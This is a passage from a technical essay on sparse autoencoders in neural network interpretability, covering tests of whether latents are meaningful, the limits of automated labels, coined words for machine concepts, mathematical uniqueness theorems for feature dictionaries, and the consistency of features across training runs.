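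These directions were only partly random, because training could move each one as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. That limit still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the SAEs could learn a great deal.

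Completely frozen directions lowered the editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.6, but at one sparsity setting they matched the ordinary SAE at detecting concepts. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Other standard measures may also be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) finds that some scores in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests, get worse as an SAE trains.

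Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, each a direction in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. TopK, the design used in several of the protein and cell studies, recovered 43%. Each dictionary had as many latents as there were true features, so most latents must have been artefacts, mixtures or duplicates.

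All four designs recovered mainly the most common features. This is a problem for the search for unfamiliar concepts, which may well be rare.

### Trying new examples

A latent may look meaningful because the examples that activate it most strongly have something in common, yet fail to activate on other examples of the same kind. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for this without naming the latent. They give a language model 15 passages that activate the latent and ask it to write 10 similar ones. The latent's *sensitivity* is the fraction of the new passages that also activate it.

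They applied the test to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with an automated description score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Most of the latents they tested did well. However, they had excluded 79% of latents at this dictionary size because examples were too rare or shortened examples no longer activated the latent. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries.

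Tian and colleagues tested whether the new passages were at fault by showing people 62 that had failed to activate their latents, without saying whether a passage had activated its latent. People rated 79% of these indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the latent. The latents therefore seem to be at fault.

This check would not work for a non-human concept. If a latent tracks a distinction that people and language models miss, the new passages may lack it even though the judges think they fit perfectly. The latent would then get a low sensitivity score for correctly staying inactive. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a new concept, though a high one is still good evidence that the latent's examples are not an accidental set.

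For a protein network, researchers could instead use natural variation, such as differences in the same stretch of sequence across related species. They would not have to ask a language model what the examples have in common.

### Removing, predicting and teaching

If removing a latent changes the network's output more than a comparable disturbance does, the network probably uses the information in that latent. This is evidence that the latent isn't just a property the network ignores. The latent could still be a mixture of other features, though, because removing a yellow latent also removes information about red and green. The test also doesn't show that the latent is one of the network's own units, since even frozen random directions allow fairly good editing.

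Training a second dictionary and checking whether a feature recurs helps rule out accidents of a single run, although *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found that two runs on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Features that recur also tend to matter more to the network's predictions. In GPT-2, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that removing them affected predictions much more than removing four times as many features that did not recur.

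Prediction is a useful test when there is an outcome outside the network, such as a protein's melting temperature. The main danger is that, with so many latents, some will pass by chance. If none of 16,384 latents had any connection with melting temperature, about 819 would pass a test at the 5% level. Testing those 819 on new proteins at the same level would leave about 41, and a third set would leave about two. A latent that keeps passing tracks something real in the data, but the network may not use it.

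None of these tests separates a mixture from a new concept. For that, researchers can vary the suspected parts. Let y be the network's score for a chess move, A a pawn structure and B an exposed king. The *interaction* is

y(A and B) − y(A only) − y(B only) + y(neither)

Suppose the score is 0 with neither part present, 1 with either one alone and 2 with both. The interaction is then 0, and the two parts fully account for the score. If the score with both is 4, the interaction is 2, because the combination adds 2 beyond the sum of the parts' separate effects. Neural networks are nonlinear, so researchers would have to compare this result with interactions between other pairs of features. They would also need a good guess about what the parts are, although they wouldn't need a name for the combination.

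Finally, researchers can try to teach the concept, as in the grandmaster study. If people then recognise new cases better than a control group does, the latent is unlikely to be noise. If they don't, that is only weak evidence that it is noise.

### When a label is only the nearest word

Dictionaries are too large for people to label by hand. EleutherAI, which develops open-source labelling tools, estimates that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also found that the models' descriptions were similar to people's. This is reassuring for ordinary concepts, but for unfamiliar ones, models and people may agree only because they share a vocabulary.

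A label can also score very well and still be mostly wrong. Korznikov and colleagues test each description on 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random passages that do not. Suppose a latent responds to some unnamed distinction among passages about birds, and the language model labels it "birds". If the label fits all 50 active passages and one of the random ones, its accuracy is 99%.

Now suppose the latent is active in one passage in 1,000, while 2% of the other passages also mention birds. In 100,000 passages, the label would match the 100 that activate the latent and about 2,000 that don't, so only about 5% of the matching passages would activate it.

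A harder test would replace the random passages with passages about birds that don't activate the latent. The accuracy of the description "birds" would then fall to 50%, which is chance. If no description does better, the latent may track a concept that has no name, but it could also be an artefact.

Some direct evidence suggests that automated labels are too broad. In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues added the automated description to the example passages when they asked for new ones. The new passages became less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general and imprecise. Latents can also get convincing labels when they shouldn't, as in Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs, where some were described as terms for measurements and quantities and others as words for people's kindness.

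The labels still carry some information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that GPT-5 could classify latents from their descriptions alone, with 88% accuracy, as recurring in nearly every run or in almost none. Descriptions of latents that rarely recur mentioned word fragments much more often.

Hewitt and colleagues discuss a similar puzzle with an older method that highlights the parts of an input that matter most to a network. People could not distinguish the results for trained networks from those for untrained ones. Hewitt and colleagues argue that either there was no difference or the measures could not describe the machine's concepts. Heap and colleagues' results fit the second possibility at least in part, since the spread over tokens differed even though the description scores did not.

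### Discovering concepts or acting on them

Dictionaries have done poorly when researchers already know which concept they want. Besides the 113 classification tasks mentioned earlier, Peng and colleagues cite Wu and co-workers' evaluation on 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected these concepts better than SAE latents did. Prompting and fine-tuning also steered a model's answers towards a concept better than SAEs did. In response to results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAEs a lower priority.

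Peng and colleagues argue that such tasks are a poor match for SAEs, whose strength is finding concepts that nobody specified in advance.

One of their examples is a method by Movva and co-workers for finding what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, select the latents that predict clicks, and have a language model turn those latents into hypotheses. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and raters found them more helpful.

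Lindsey and co-workers traced how a language model adds 36 and 59. One active latent responded to adding a number near 40 to a number near 50, and another responded to sums ending in 5. People have no word for the concept "roughly 40 plus roughly 50", but anyone can understand it, so it is non-human only in the mildest sense.

The argument depends on errors mattering less for discovery, and Peng and colleagues give a good reason to think they do. Once researchers have drawn a hypothesis from a latent, they can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the latent. A latent that misses half the relevant headlines is a poor detector, but it can still lead researchers to the right idea.

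However, this only corrects bad suggestions. If the dictionary leaves out a concept, no latent will suggest it and no later check will reveal the omission. Peng and colleagues attribute the poor results on known concepts partly to information that SAEs lose in reconstruction, and this loss must also limit discovery.

The method's final step also requires describing the latent in words. If the description is only the nearest available word, researchers will test that word and discard whatever was new about the latent. They could avoid this by comparing the latent with its description on new data. If the latent explains 10% of the variation in clicks and labels based on its description explain only 4%, the description has probably missed something, though what it missed might be a second familiar concept rather than a new one.

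Peng and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that the most important problems may involve known concepts, as making a model less sycophantic does. If so, their argument would be correct but would not justify much more research on SAEs.

### New words for machine concepts

If no existing word fits, researchers can coin one. Hewitt and colleagues propose adding a new word to a language model's vocabulary and training only that word's vector, while keeping all the existing weights fixed. The training examples pair requests that contain the word with answers that show the desired concept.

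Most of the paper's examples teach the model a human concept, but one tries to capture a concept of the model's own. Gemma, an open model from Google, wrote several answers to each question and scored them itself. A new word, written *good* with a subscript M for "machine", was then trained to represent the difference between the best and worst answers. Gemma's scores for its own answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when it was asked for an "extremely good" answer in this sense, and 3.2 when it was asked for an "extremely not good" one. In the published example, the good answer is an effusive recipe for tiramisu and the bad one is a refusal, so the concept was not especially alien to humans.

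Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested new words for seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattering answers and wrong answers. On average, each word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples.

They then asked Gemma what each new word meant and checked the answer by replacing the word with it. Longer explanations closed 83% of the gap on average, while the best single-word synonyms closed 39%.

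This measure depends heavily on how well Gemma explains itself, not only on how much a nearest word leaves out. One concept was to use the word "like" very often. Anyone could explain that, but Gemma's long explanation closed only 32% of the gap, and its best synonym closed 5%.

The strangest synonym was "lack", which Gemma offered for a word that produced single-sentence answers. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to a request cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*. But the concept is brevity, and only its link with "lack" is unfamiliar. Testing other nouns that don't fit the sentence would show whether the effect is specific to "lack".

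In the original proposal for new words, Hewitt and colleagues accept that it may be possible to describe any concept at length with existing words, but argue that short words are easier to reuse and combine, as "house" is in "houseboat". They also argue that a new word reminds researchers that a machine's notion of sentiment may differ from their own. These are good reasons to name a concept once there is evidence for it, but the name itself is not evidence, because people can just as easily coin a word for an artefact.

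A name also conveys little to someone who has never encountered the concept. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a finding that machine translation performance nearly halved on average when a recently coined word replaced a near-synonym in a sentence. People would struggle in the same way with a word for an unfamiliar chess or protein concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a new word only helps if the learner can grasp the concept.

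Their method also requires a model that can use ordinary language. AlphaZero, ESM-2 and Geneformer cannot generate an explanation of a new word. Researchers could still name a latent in one of these models, but people would have to learn what the name means from examples.

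## When mathematics guarantees a unique set of features

Coining a word for a latent makes little sense if another dictionary could divide the same activations differently but equally well. Mathematicians have studied this problem under the name *sparse coding* and have proved that under certain conditions only one dictionary can fit the data. The proofs assume that the activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, so they can't show that a real network has such directions.

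### Why sparse data can have only one dictionary

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved an especially general result, which appeared in a journal in 2015. They consider data of the form

y = Aa

where A has m columns and a is a list of m strengths, at most k of which are nonzero. Their question is when A is the only dictionary that fits. Two trivial changes don't count: renumbering the columns, and rescaling a column while adjusting its strengths to match.

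The main requirement is the *spark condition*. It holds if two different lists with at most k nonzero strengths never give the same activation. The three colour directions at 120° meet it for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because red and green at strength 1 give the same point as blue at strength −1. (Hillar and Sommer allow negative strengths.)

A small case shows why sparsity can determine the dictionary. If three directions are at right angles and two are active at a time, the activations fill three planes, one for each pair. Another dictionary with three latents, two active at a time, must fill the same three planes. These planes cross only along the original directions, so the other dictionary's latents must also lie along those directions.

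We also need enough data to identify the planes. Any two activations lie on some plane through zero, so two from each plane would prove nothing. Hillar and Sommer show that three random activations from each plane, nine in total, are enough with probability one. The general number is

(k + 1) × (number of ways to choose k features out of m)

The number of activations required grows extremely fast, and exceeds 10⁸¹ for 4,096 features with 32 active at a time. Hillar and Sommer note that much less data seems to be enough in computer experiments, but their proof doesn't cover those cases. The proof also requires the dictionary to reconstruct the data exactly, which SAEs don't do.

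### The atomic theory

Researchers don't know how many features a real network has or how many are active at a time, so they need to compare dictionaries of different sizes. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, provide a theorem for this. (Peng also led the paper that defends SAEs as a tool for discovery.) They start from a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis:

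f(x) = Az(x)

Here f(x) is the activation on input x, and A has M columns of length 1, one for each *atomic* feature. The strengths z(x) are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero. A also has to be well-behaved, which means that for some fixed γ between 0 and 1,

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries

Two lists with at most K nonzero strengths each differ in at most 2K entries, so the condition ensures that clearly different lists give clearly different activations. The three colours satisfy it with γ = 0.71 if only one colour is active at a time. They fail it if two can be active at once (K = 2), because v = (1, 1, 1) gives zero.

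The theorem also requires *richness*. Every combination of K features must occur, and the inputs with each combination must vary so much in feature strength that no finite number of smaller subspaces contains them all. To see why the strengths must vary, suppose red, green and blue lie at right angles, and every input has exactly two of them, always at strength 1. A dictionary with latents for yellow, magenta and cyan then describes each input with one latent instead of two. If the strengths vary, one latent is no longer enough, because the yellow latent alone can't represent red at 2 with green at 1.

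Under these conditions, Peng and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that any other well-behaved dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly is less economical:

- No dictionary of any size can manage with fewer than K latents per input.
- A dictionary with fewer than M latents must use at least 2K of them for some input.
- A dictionary with M latents, at most K of them active, is the same dictionary in a different order.

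If a dictionary can represent every input exactly with at most 32 active features, any smaller exact dictionary needs at least 64 for some input. A simple example is a network with four features, red, green, blue and yellow, where yellow lies halfway between red and green and only one feature is active at a time. If we remove the yellow latent, the dictionary can still represent yellow, but it needs both red and green.

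Larger savings cost far more. For almost any choice of directions in d dimensions, a rival with M′ latents must use at least

1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M

of them for some input. With 100,000 features in 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary that is 10% smaller would need at least 309 active latents, however few the original used.

To prove Theorem 1, Peng and colleagues link each atomic direction to the rival directions needed to rebuild it. They show that if the rival always uses fewer than 2K latents, each atomic direction can be matched with a different rival direction, so the rival must have at least as many directions. They used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and provide formal checks in Lean, a language for verifying proofs.

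It is much less clear how well real networks meet these conditions. In chess, the white king can't stand on e1 and g1 at once, so features for pieces on squares violate richness. Features for the amino acid at a given position in a protein also violate it, because each position holds only one amino acid. Richness also requires infinitely many inputs, because a finite set of activations always lies on a finite set of lines through zero. Chess has a finite number of positions, so the condition is at best an idealisation there. A violation means that Theorem 1 no longer rules out several dictionaries fitting, though there may still be only one that fits.

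Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem could even count against the linear representation hypothesis. If networks had one set of atomic features, we might expect every SAE to find it, but the features an SAE finds vary with its size, training data and random initialization.

### Which features a small dictionary must find

Peng and colleagues explain this variation with a second theorem, the *recovery principle*. It applies to dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature and that only approximately rebuild the activations. Such dictionaries should recover the most common features first, and more features as they grow.

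Let pᵢ be the *prevalence* of feature i, which is the share of inputs where it is active. Let T(m) be the sum of the prevalences of all features except the m most common. A dictionary with m latents recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the feature and is active on nearly the same inputs.

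The proof compares a well-trained dictionary with one that contains the m most common features and ignores the rest. The second dictionary would have an error roughly proportional to T(m), and the trained one should do about as well. If the trained dictionary missed a feature whose prevalence is much greater than T(m), its error would be too large.

As an example, suppose prevalence falls as the inverse square of rank, so the tenth most common feature is 100 times rarer than the most common one. The sum of 1/r² over all ranks beyond m is about 1/m. If we set C to 1, the condition for the feature at rank r becomes

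1/r² ≥ 1/m, or r ≤ √m

A dictionary with 4,096 latents is then guaranteed to recover 64 features, and one with 131,072 latents about 362. The second dictionary is 32 times as large but is guaranteed to recover less than six times as many features.

These figures show how the guarantee grows, but the actual guarantee is far weaker because C is much larger than 1. Working through the proof with K = 32 gives a value of C above 10³⁰⁰⁰, so a dictionary would need more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ latents before the theorem guaranteed a single feature. Such constants often come from cautious steps in a proof, and Peng and colleagues report that simulated dictionaries recover a much larger share of features than the bound implies. Evidence for the principle at practical sizes must therefore come from experiments. If the principle holds, dictionaries of different sizes, or trained on different data, should share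 many features, which Peng and colleagues tested on two text-embedding models.

The principle doesn't require every combination of features to occur, so it can handle the two king squares. It requires that, for any two features, each sometimes appears without the other, that exactly K features are active at a time, and that their strengths vary over a continuous range. The trained dictionary must also be well-behaved, use the right K, and have an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

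This last condition explains why the SAE that found mostly wrong directions in the Sparse Transformer doesn't contradict the principle. The lowest possible error there was zero, and an error of 4% is not within any constant factor of zero.

Because dictionaries recover common features first, finding rare ones takes a larger dictionary. In the inverse-square example, finding a feature at rank 1,000 would take a dictionary with a million latents. But how common a feature is depends on the data, so researchers could instead choose inputs where such a feature is likely to be common, such as games between engines for a chess dictionary.

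### Features that occur together

No amount of data can separate two features that always occur together. If their strengths always have the same ratio, a single latent can replace both. If the ratio varies, the two directions span a plane, and many other pairs of directions can reconstruct the same points equally well.

In cell data, two genes that are always active together could produce such a pair. To tell which directions are right, researchers would need cells where one gene is active without the other, perhaps because they have reduced the other's activity. An ablation wouldn't settle the question, because it removes whichever direction the dictionary provides.

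Uniqueness also fails when one feature never occurs without another. Call the broader feature the parent and the narrower one the child. For example, a residue can't be in a buried helix without being in a helix. With parent i and child j, Peng and colleagues give the identity

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ)

for any λ of zero or more. It takes some of the parent's direction out of the child's and makes up for this by raising the parent's strength. Suppose the direction for helices is (1, 0), the direction for buried helices is (0, 1), and their strengths are 3 and 2. With λ = 0.5, there are two ways to write the same activation:

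- original: 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2)
- shifted: 4 × (1, 0) + 2 × (−0.5, 1) = (3, 2)

Both use two latents, and each latent is active on the same inputs as before, so sparsity and reconstruction error give no reason to prefer either.

The choice of dictionary affects interventions. Removing the buried-helix latent's contribution leaves (3, 0) with the original dictionary and (4, 0) with the shifted one. Steering towards buried helices with the shifted dictionary also weakens the general helix feature. Two researchers could therefore agree on what every latent responds to and still get different results from ablation or steering.

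Peng and colleagues accept this ambiguity. Their third theorem covers families of three features, one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. It guarantees that a large enough dictionary has latents active on nearly the same inputs as each feature, but it doesn't guarantee their directions.

The theory also offers an explanation for feature splitting. Suppose a parent feature for pets has child features for cats and dogs. If a dictionary has only one latent for these features, that latent will respond to all pets. With two, it does better with one for "pet plus cat" and one for "pet plus dog", so the general pet latent disappears. With three, it can represent each feature separately, and the pet latent returns. Peng and colleagues call the mixed latents *molecules*. They add that the pet latent can also disappear when researchers allow too few latents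 to be active at once, because mixed latents need only one active latent per animal instead of two.

If this is right, splitting is a sign that the dictionary is too small or too sparse, not that the network lacks a fixed set of features. The explanation still depends on the theory's assumption that features stop splitting at some smallest level.

### Features that are curves or surfaces

Some language models represent the weekdays as points on a circle, which fits the theory less easily because a circle has no natural set of directions. Four latents pointing north, south, east and west can represent any point on it with at most two active at a time, and they would work just as well if we rotated all four by 10°. Seven latents, one for each weekday, would also represent the seven days exactly.

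The atomic theorems don't apply directly to these latents. North and south cancel out, so a dictionary that contains both is not well-behaved. The strengths of the active latents also depend on each other, because they must combine to give a point on the circle.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest treating the whole shape as the feature. They cite Engels and co-workers for the weekday circle and report further examples in Llama 3.1 8B, such as colours that lie on a bowl-shaped surface. The network seems to use these shapes, because when the researchers gradually moved activations from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's outputs changed smoothly.

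In their model, an activation is a sum of points on a few curves or surfaces, which mathematicians call *manifolds*:

x = m₁ + m₂ + … , with each m on its own manifold

The linear representation hypothesis is the special case where every manifold is a ray from zero. An SAE can *capture* a manifold with a small group of latents that together represent every point on it, or *tile* it with latents that each cover a small region. Bhalla and colleagues find that real SAEs mix the two, with many redundant latents, and call this *dilution*.

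Bhalla and colleagues argue that SAEs disagree from one run to the next because there are many equally valid ways to tile the same curve. A latent for one small patch may also be hard to interpret by itself, especially when the concept is unfamiliar and nobody knows that the patches belong together. They therefore developed a method that groups latents by which ones tend to be active together or to exclude each other. In artificial data, it recovered the original shapes without labels.

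Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, change the dictionary itself. They cite Hindupur and co-workers for the idea that every such method amounts to a hypothesis about how the activations arise. An SAE assumes separate directions, so it is likely to describe a circle in terms of separate directions. Their *block-sparse featurizers* replace single latents with blocks of directions and limit the number of active blocks. Within an active block, the strengths can take any value:

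x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …

Each D is now a small set of directions and each z a short list of strengths. Any rotation Q of the directions in a block gives the same result, because

zD = (zQᵀ)(QD)

The block as a whole may still be unique even though its directions are not. This weaker kind of uniqueness is probably the right one for a circle.

Fel and colleagues tested the method on artificial sums of known shapes, including circles, spheres and single directions. Their blocks explained 93 to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for the latents of a TopK SAE. We would expect the blocks to do better here, because the data had exactly the structure they assume. Some evidence from real networks also supports the blocks. In DINOv3, an image model, blocks described the activations more compactly than single directions did, and most of the concepts they found had two to four dimensions.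 In InceptionV1, an older image network, a set of neurons known for detecting curves at different angles read from a single continuous manifold.

Peng and colleagues reply that atomic features can also produce such shapes. Suppose a network has one feature for each month, and a date near the end of January weakly activates both the January and February features. Over the year, the strengths of the twelve features then trace a ring, even if their directions have no special arrangement.

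To demonstrate this, they gave a text-embedding model all 366 dates in the form "March 5" and selected twelve month-related latents from a dictionary of 131,072. The strengths of these latents alone were enough to recover a curved structure for the year. Eight colour latents did the same for 374 colours.

This shows that the curves are compatible with atomic features, but not that the features are atomic. The twelve latents could equally be tiles on a continuous curve. Months are also an easy case for the test, because each input contains the name of a month, and Peng and colleagues chose the latents after looking at the data. For a curve that represents an unfamiliar property, researchers would have nothing like a calendar to suggest where one feature ends and the next begins. If the boundaries moved whenever researchers retrained the dictionary, that would be evidence that the latents are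 tiles rather than atomic features.

### Training methods with guarantees

Even if only one dictionary fits, training may not find it. Hillar and Sommer leave this problem open, and most SAE training methods have no guarantee of finding the right dictionary. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), Chen, Sheen and colleagues present what they believe is the first SAE training algorithm proven to recover the true features.

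They assume that the activations are sparse sums of unknown features with no negative strengths. Each latent computes

z = σ(w·x + b)

where σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU and b is a *bias*. A higher bias makes the latent active more often. During training, the algorithm lowers the bias of latents that are active too often and raises it for those that are hardly ever active. Chen and colleagues prove that this recovers every feature if the data come from their statistical model and meet some further conditions. They also ran an improved variant on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, where it learned more consistent features than TopK SAEs. But nobody knows the true features of those models, so the experiments can't confirm that it recovered them.

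*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) avoids this difficulty by redefining identifiability as agreement between separate training runs. Agreement is easier to measure than correctness, and is necessary but not sufficient for it.

Even when two dictionaries contain the same directions, their encoders may use different latents for the same input. If both dictionaries contain red, green and yellow, for example, one encoder may represent a yellow input with the yellow latent and the other with the red and green latents. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can be equally accurate but use different latents on some inputs.

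They also prove a positive result, with conditions similar to those of the atomic theory. The directions must be well-behaved, but only for combinations that occur in the data. No two latents may always occur together, and their strengths must vary enough. Under these conditions, as the reconstruction error falls to zero, so do the differences between two runs' directions and strengths.

Nelson and colleagues therefore made three changes to the TopK SAE. They allowed negative strengths, added a penalty for directions that overlap too much, and replaced the simple encoder with one that refines its answer over five steps. The table shows how much the sets of active latents overlapped between two runs. If each run has 40 active latents and 23 of them match, the overlap is 23 out of 57 distinct latents, or 0.40.

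| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| With negative strengths | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| With overlap penalty added | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| With five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

On artificial data, the version with all three changes gives almost perfect agreement. The ordinary TopK SAE was at a disadvantage there because the true strengths could be negative, which its latents can't represent. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2, the same version gives the lowest agreement of the four, although it has the lowest reconstruction error.

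Nelson and colleagues think that training gets stuck in different solutions. Another possibility is that real activations aren't exact sparse sums, so several dictionaries fit them about equally well. The theorem can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it concerns what happens as the error approaches zero, and the error on Pythia-160M was still 0.148. But given the contrast with the artificial data, a method that finds the right features in a simulation may not find them in a real network.

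### Correct dictionaries without recognisable concepts

These theorems set conditions on the number of features, their directions, how often they occur and how much their strengths vary. None of the conditions depends on what the features mean, so a network that plays chess in a way nobody understands could meet all of them.

Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which a correct dictionary looked meaningless. Researchers compressed small patches of natural images with a random matrix, then trained a dictionary on the result. The dictionary's directions looked like random noise, but when the researchers compared the directions' strengths with the original patches, they recovered the edge-like patterns that a dictionary normally learns from images. Hillar and Sommer conclude that obvious structure in a dictionary should not be the only criterion of success.

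They also cite the discovery that sparse coding could split certain electrical signals from the rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, into components that were active at particular places. These signals had been considered largely uninformative about the animal's location. The researchers could check the result because they knew where the rat was.

Peng and colleagues also suggest that sparsity may explain why people can understand so many SAE features. If people and AI systems both describe the world with a few concepts at a time, they may be under pressure to use the same ones. They present this as a hypothesis, and Theorem 1 doesn't directly support it. The theorem compares two dictionaries for the same activations, but a grandmaster and AlphaZero may represent the same chess position differently, so each could have a unique set of features and share none with the other.

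## Whether separate dictionaries and separate models agree

If a network has one correct dictionary and training can find it, two training runs on the same activations should end with the same latents. Researchers have tested this mainly in language models, by changing the random seed, the dictionary size, the training data or the network itself. The first results were evidence against a canonical feature basis. Some studies from 2026 are more favourable, although part of the difference may come from how they count a match.

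### Two runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights.

The latents of an SAE have no natural order, and latent 17 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose therefore paired every latent i in the first run with a different latent π(i) in the second, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity:

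maximise over π: Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d′_π(i))

They did this once for the decoder directions and once for the encoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. By this rule, the two runs shared 42% of their latents. The 30% mentioned earlier for Llama 3 8B comes from the same test on a dictionary four times as large.

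The share of latents with a counterpart in another run rose only slowly as more runs were added. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had none in any of the other eight.

Some unmatched latents track real patterns. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted its activity fairly well (a score of 0.865 out of 1). Its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other run was only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss patterns that are easy to describe, and it is unlikely to find a larger share of the patterns that nobody can describe.

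Agreement fell as the dictionary grew and as more latents could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with the older penalty on the size of z agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with that penalty had found over 90% agreement between runs on GPT-2.

Shared starting weights can also produce agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Similar latents in two Gemma Scope dictionaries may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem.

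Some of the disagreement comes from too little data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a strict match in the full-data SAE rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Yet the reconstructions were already close to those of the full-data SAE, and automated description scores were sometimes higher with less data, so a researcher could not have told from either measure that nearly all the latents were different.

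### What a small dictionary misses

A canonical basis must also be complete, and its parts must be indivisible. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested both properties in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

The test for completeness, called *stitching*, adds latents from a large dictionary to a small one and measures the change in reconstruction error. Suppose an activation contains red at strength 2. If the small dictionary has no red latent, its squared error is 4, and adding the large dictionary's red latent removes the error. If the small dictionary already has a red latent, the reconstruction now contains red at strength 4, and the error rises from 0 to 4. A latent that lowers the error carries information that the small dictionary lacked.

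Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, and such latents tended to lower reconstruction error. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the error was 0.59 higher than usual in the smallest dictionary but only 0.29 higher in the larger one.

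Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and researchers can't treat one as a full list of a network's concepts. This is consistent with the atomic theory of Peng and colleagues, which predicts that a small dictionary recovers only the most common features.

### Splitting, composites and absorption

The other latents in the larger dictionary overlapped with latents in the smaller one, often because of feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an example in which a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into latents for letters, digits and encoded text. If latents keep splitting like this as dictionaries get larger, none of them is indivisible.

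A larger dictionary can also combine features instead of separating them. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, but each input activates two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training that penalises activity favours the nine latents, even though colour and shape are the simpler parts.

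To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents:

dᵢ ≈ m₁u₁ + m₂u₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of one latent, each u is a direction that many latents share, and each m is the strength of that direction. The meta-SAE had 2,304 directions and used about four per latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of these directions picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

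Many latents thus have recognisable parts, but they may also contain something else. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, and whatever is specific to Einstein may lie in the other 45%.

The same caution applies to unnamed concepts. If a meta-SAE broke an unlabelled latent down into familiar parts, the latent would look like a non-human concept only in the mildest sense, but the part the meta-SAE failed to explain might contain something new.

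*Absorption* is a related problem in which a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over its job. Consider a latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Let their directions be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and suppose the word "lion" gives the activation (1, 1). There are two exact ways to write it:

- separate: 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), with two active latents
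- absorbed: 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), with one active latent

The second way is sparser, so training favours a "lion" latent that also encodes the first letter. The general latent then responds to words that start with L, except "lion".

We can recognise this exception as a flaw because we know how "lion" is spelled. With an unfamiliar chess or protein concept, a researcher might mistake a similar exception for part of the concept's definition.

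Absorption probably isn't the main reason runs disagree. Paulo and Belrose point out that longer training tends to increase absorption but made their dictionaries more similar.

### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

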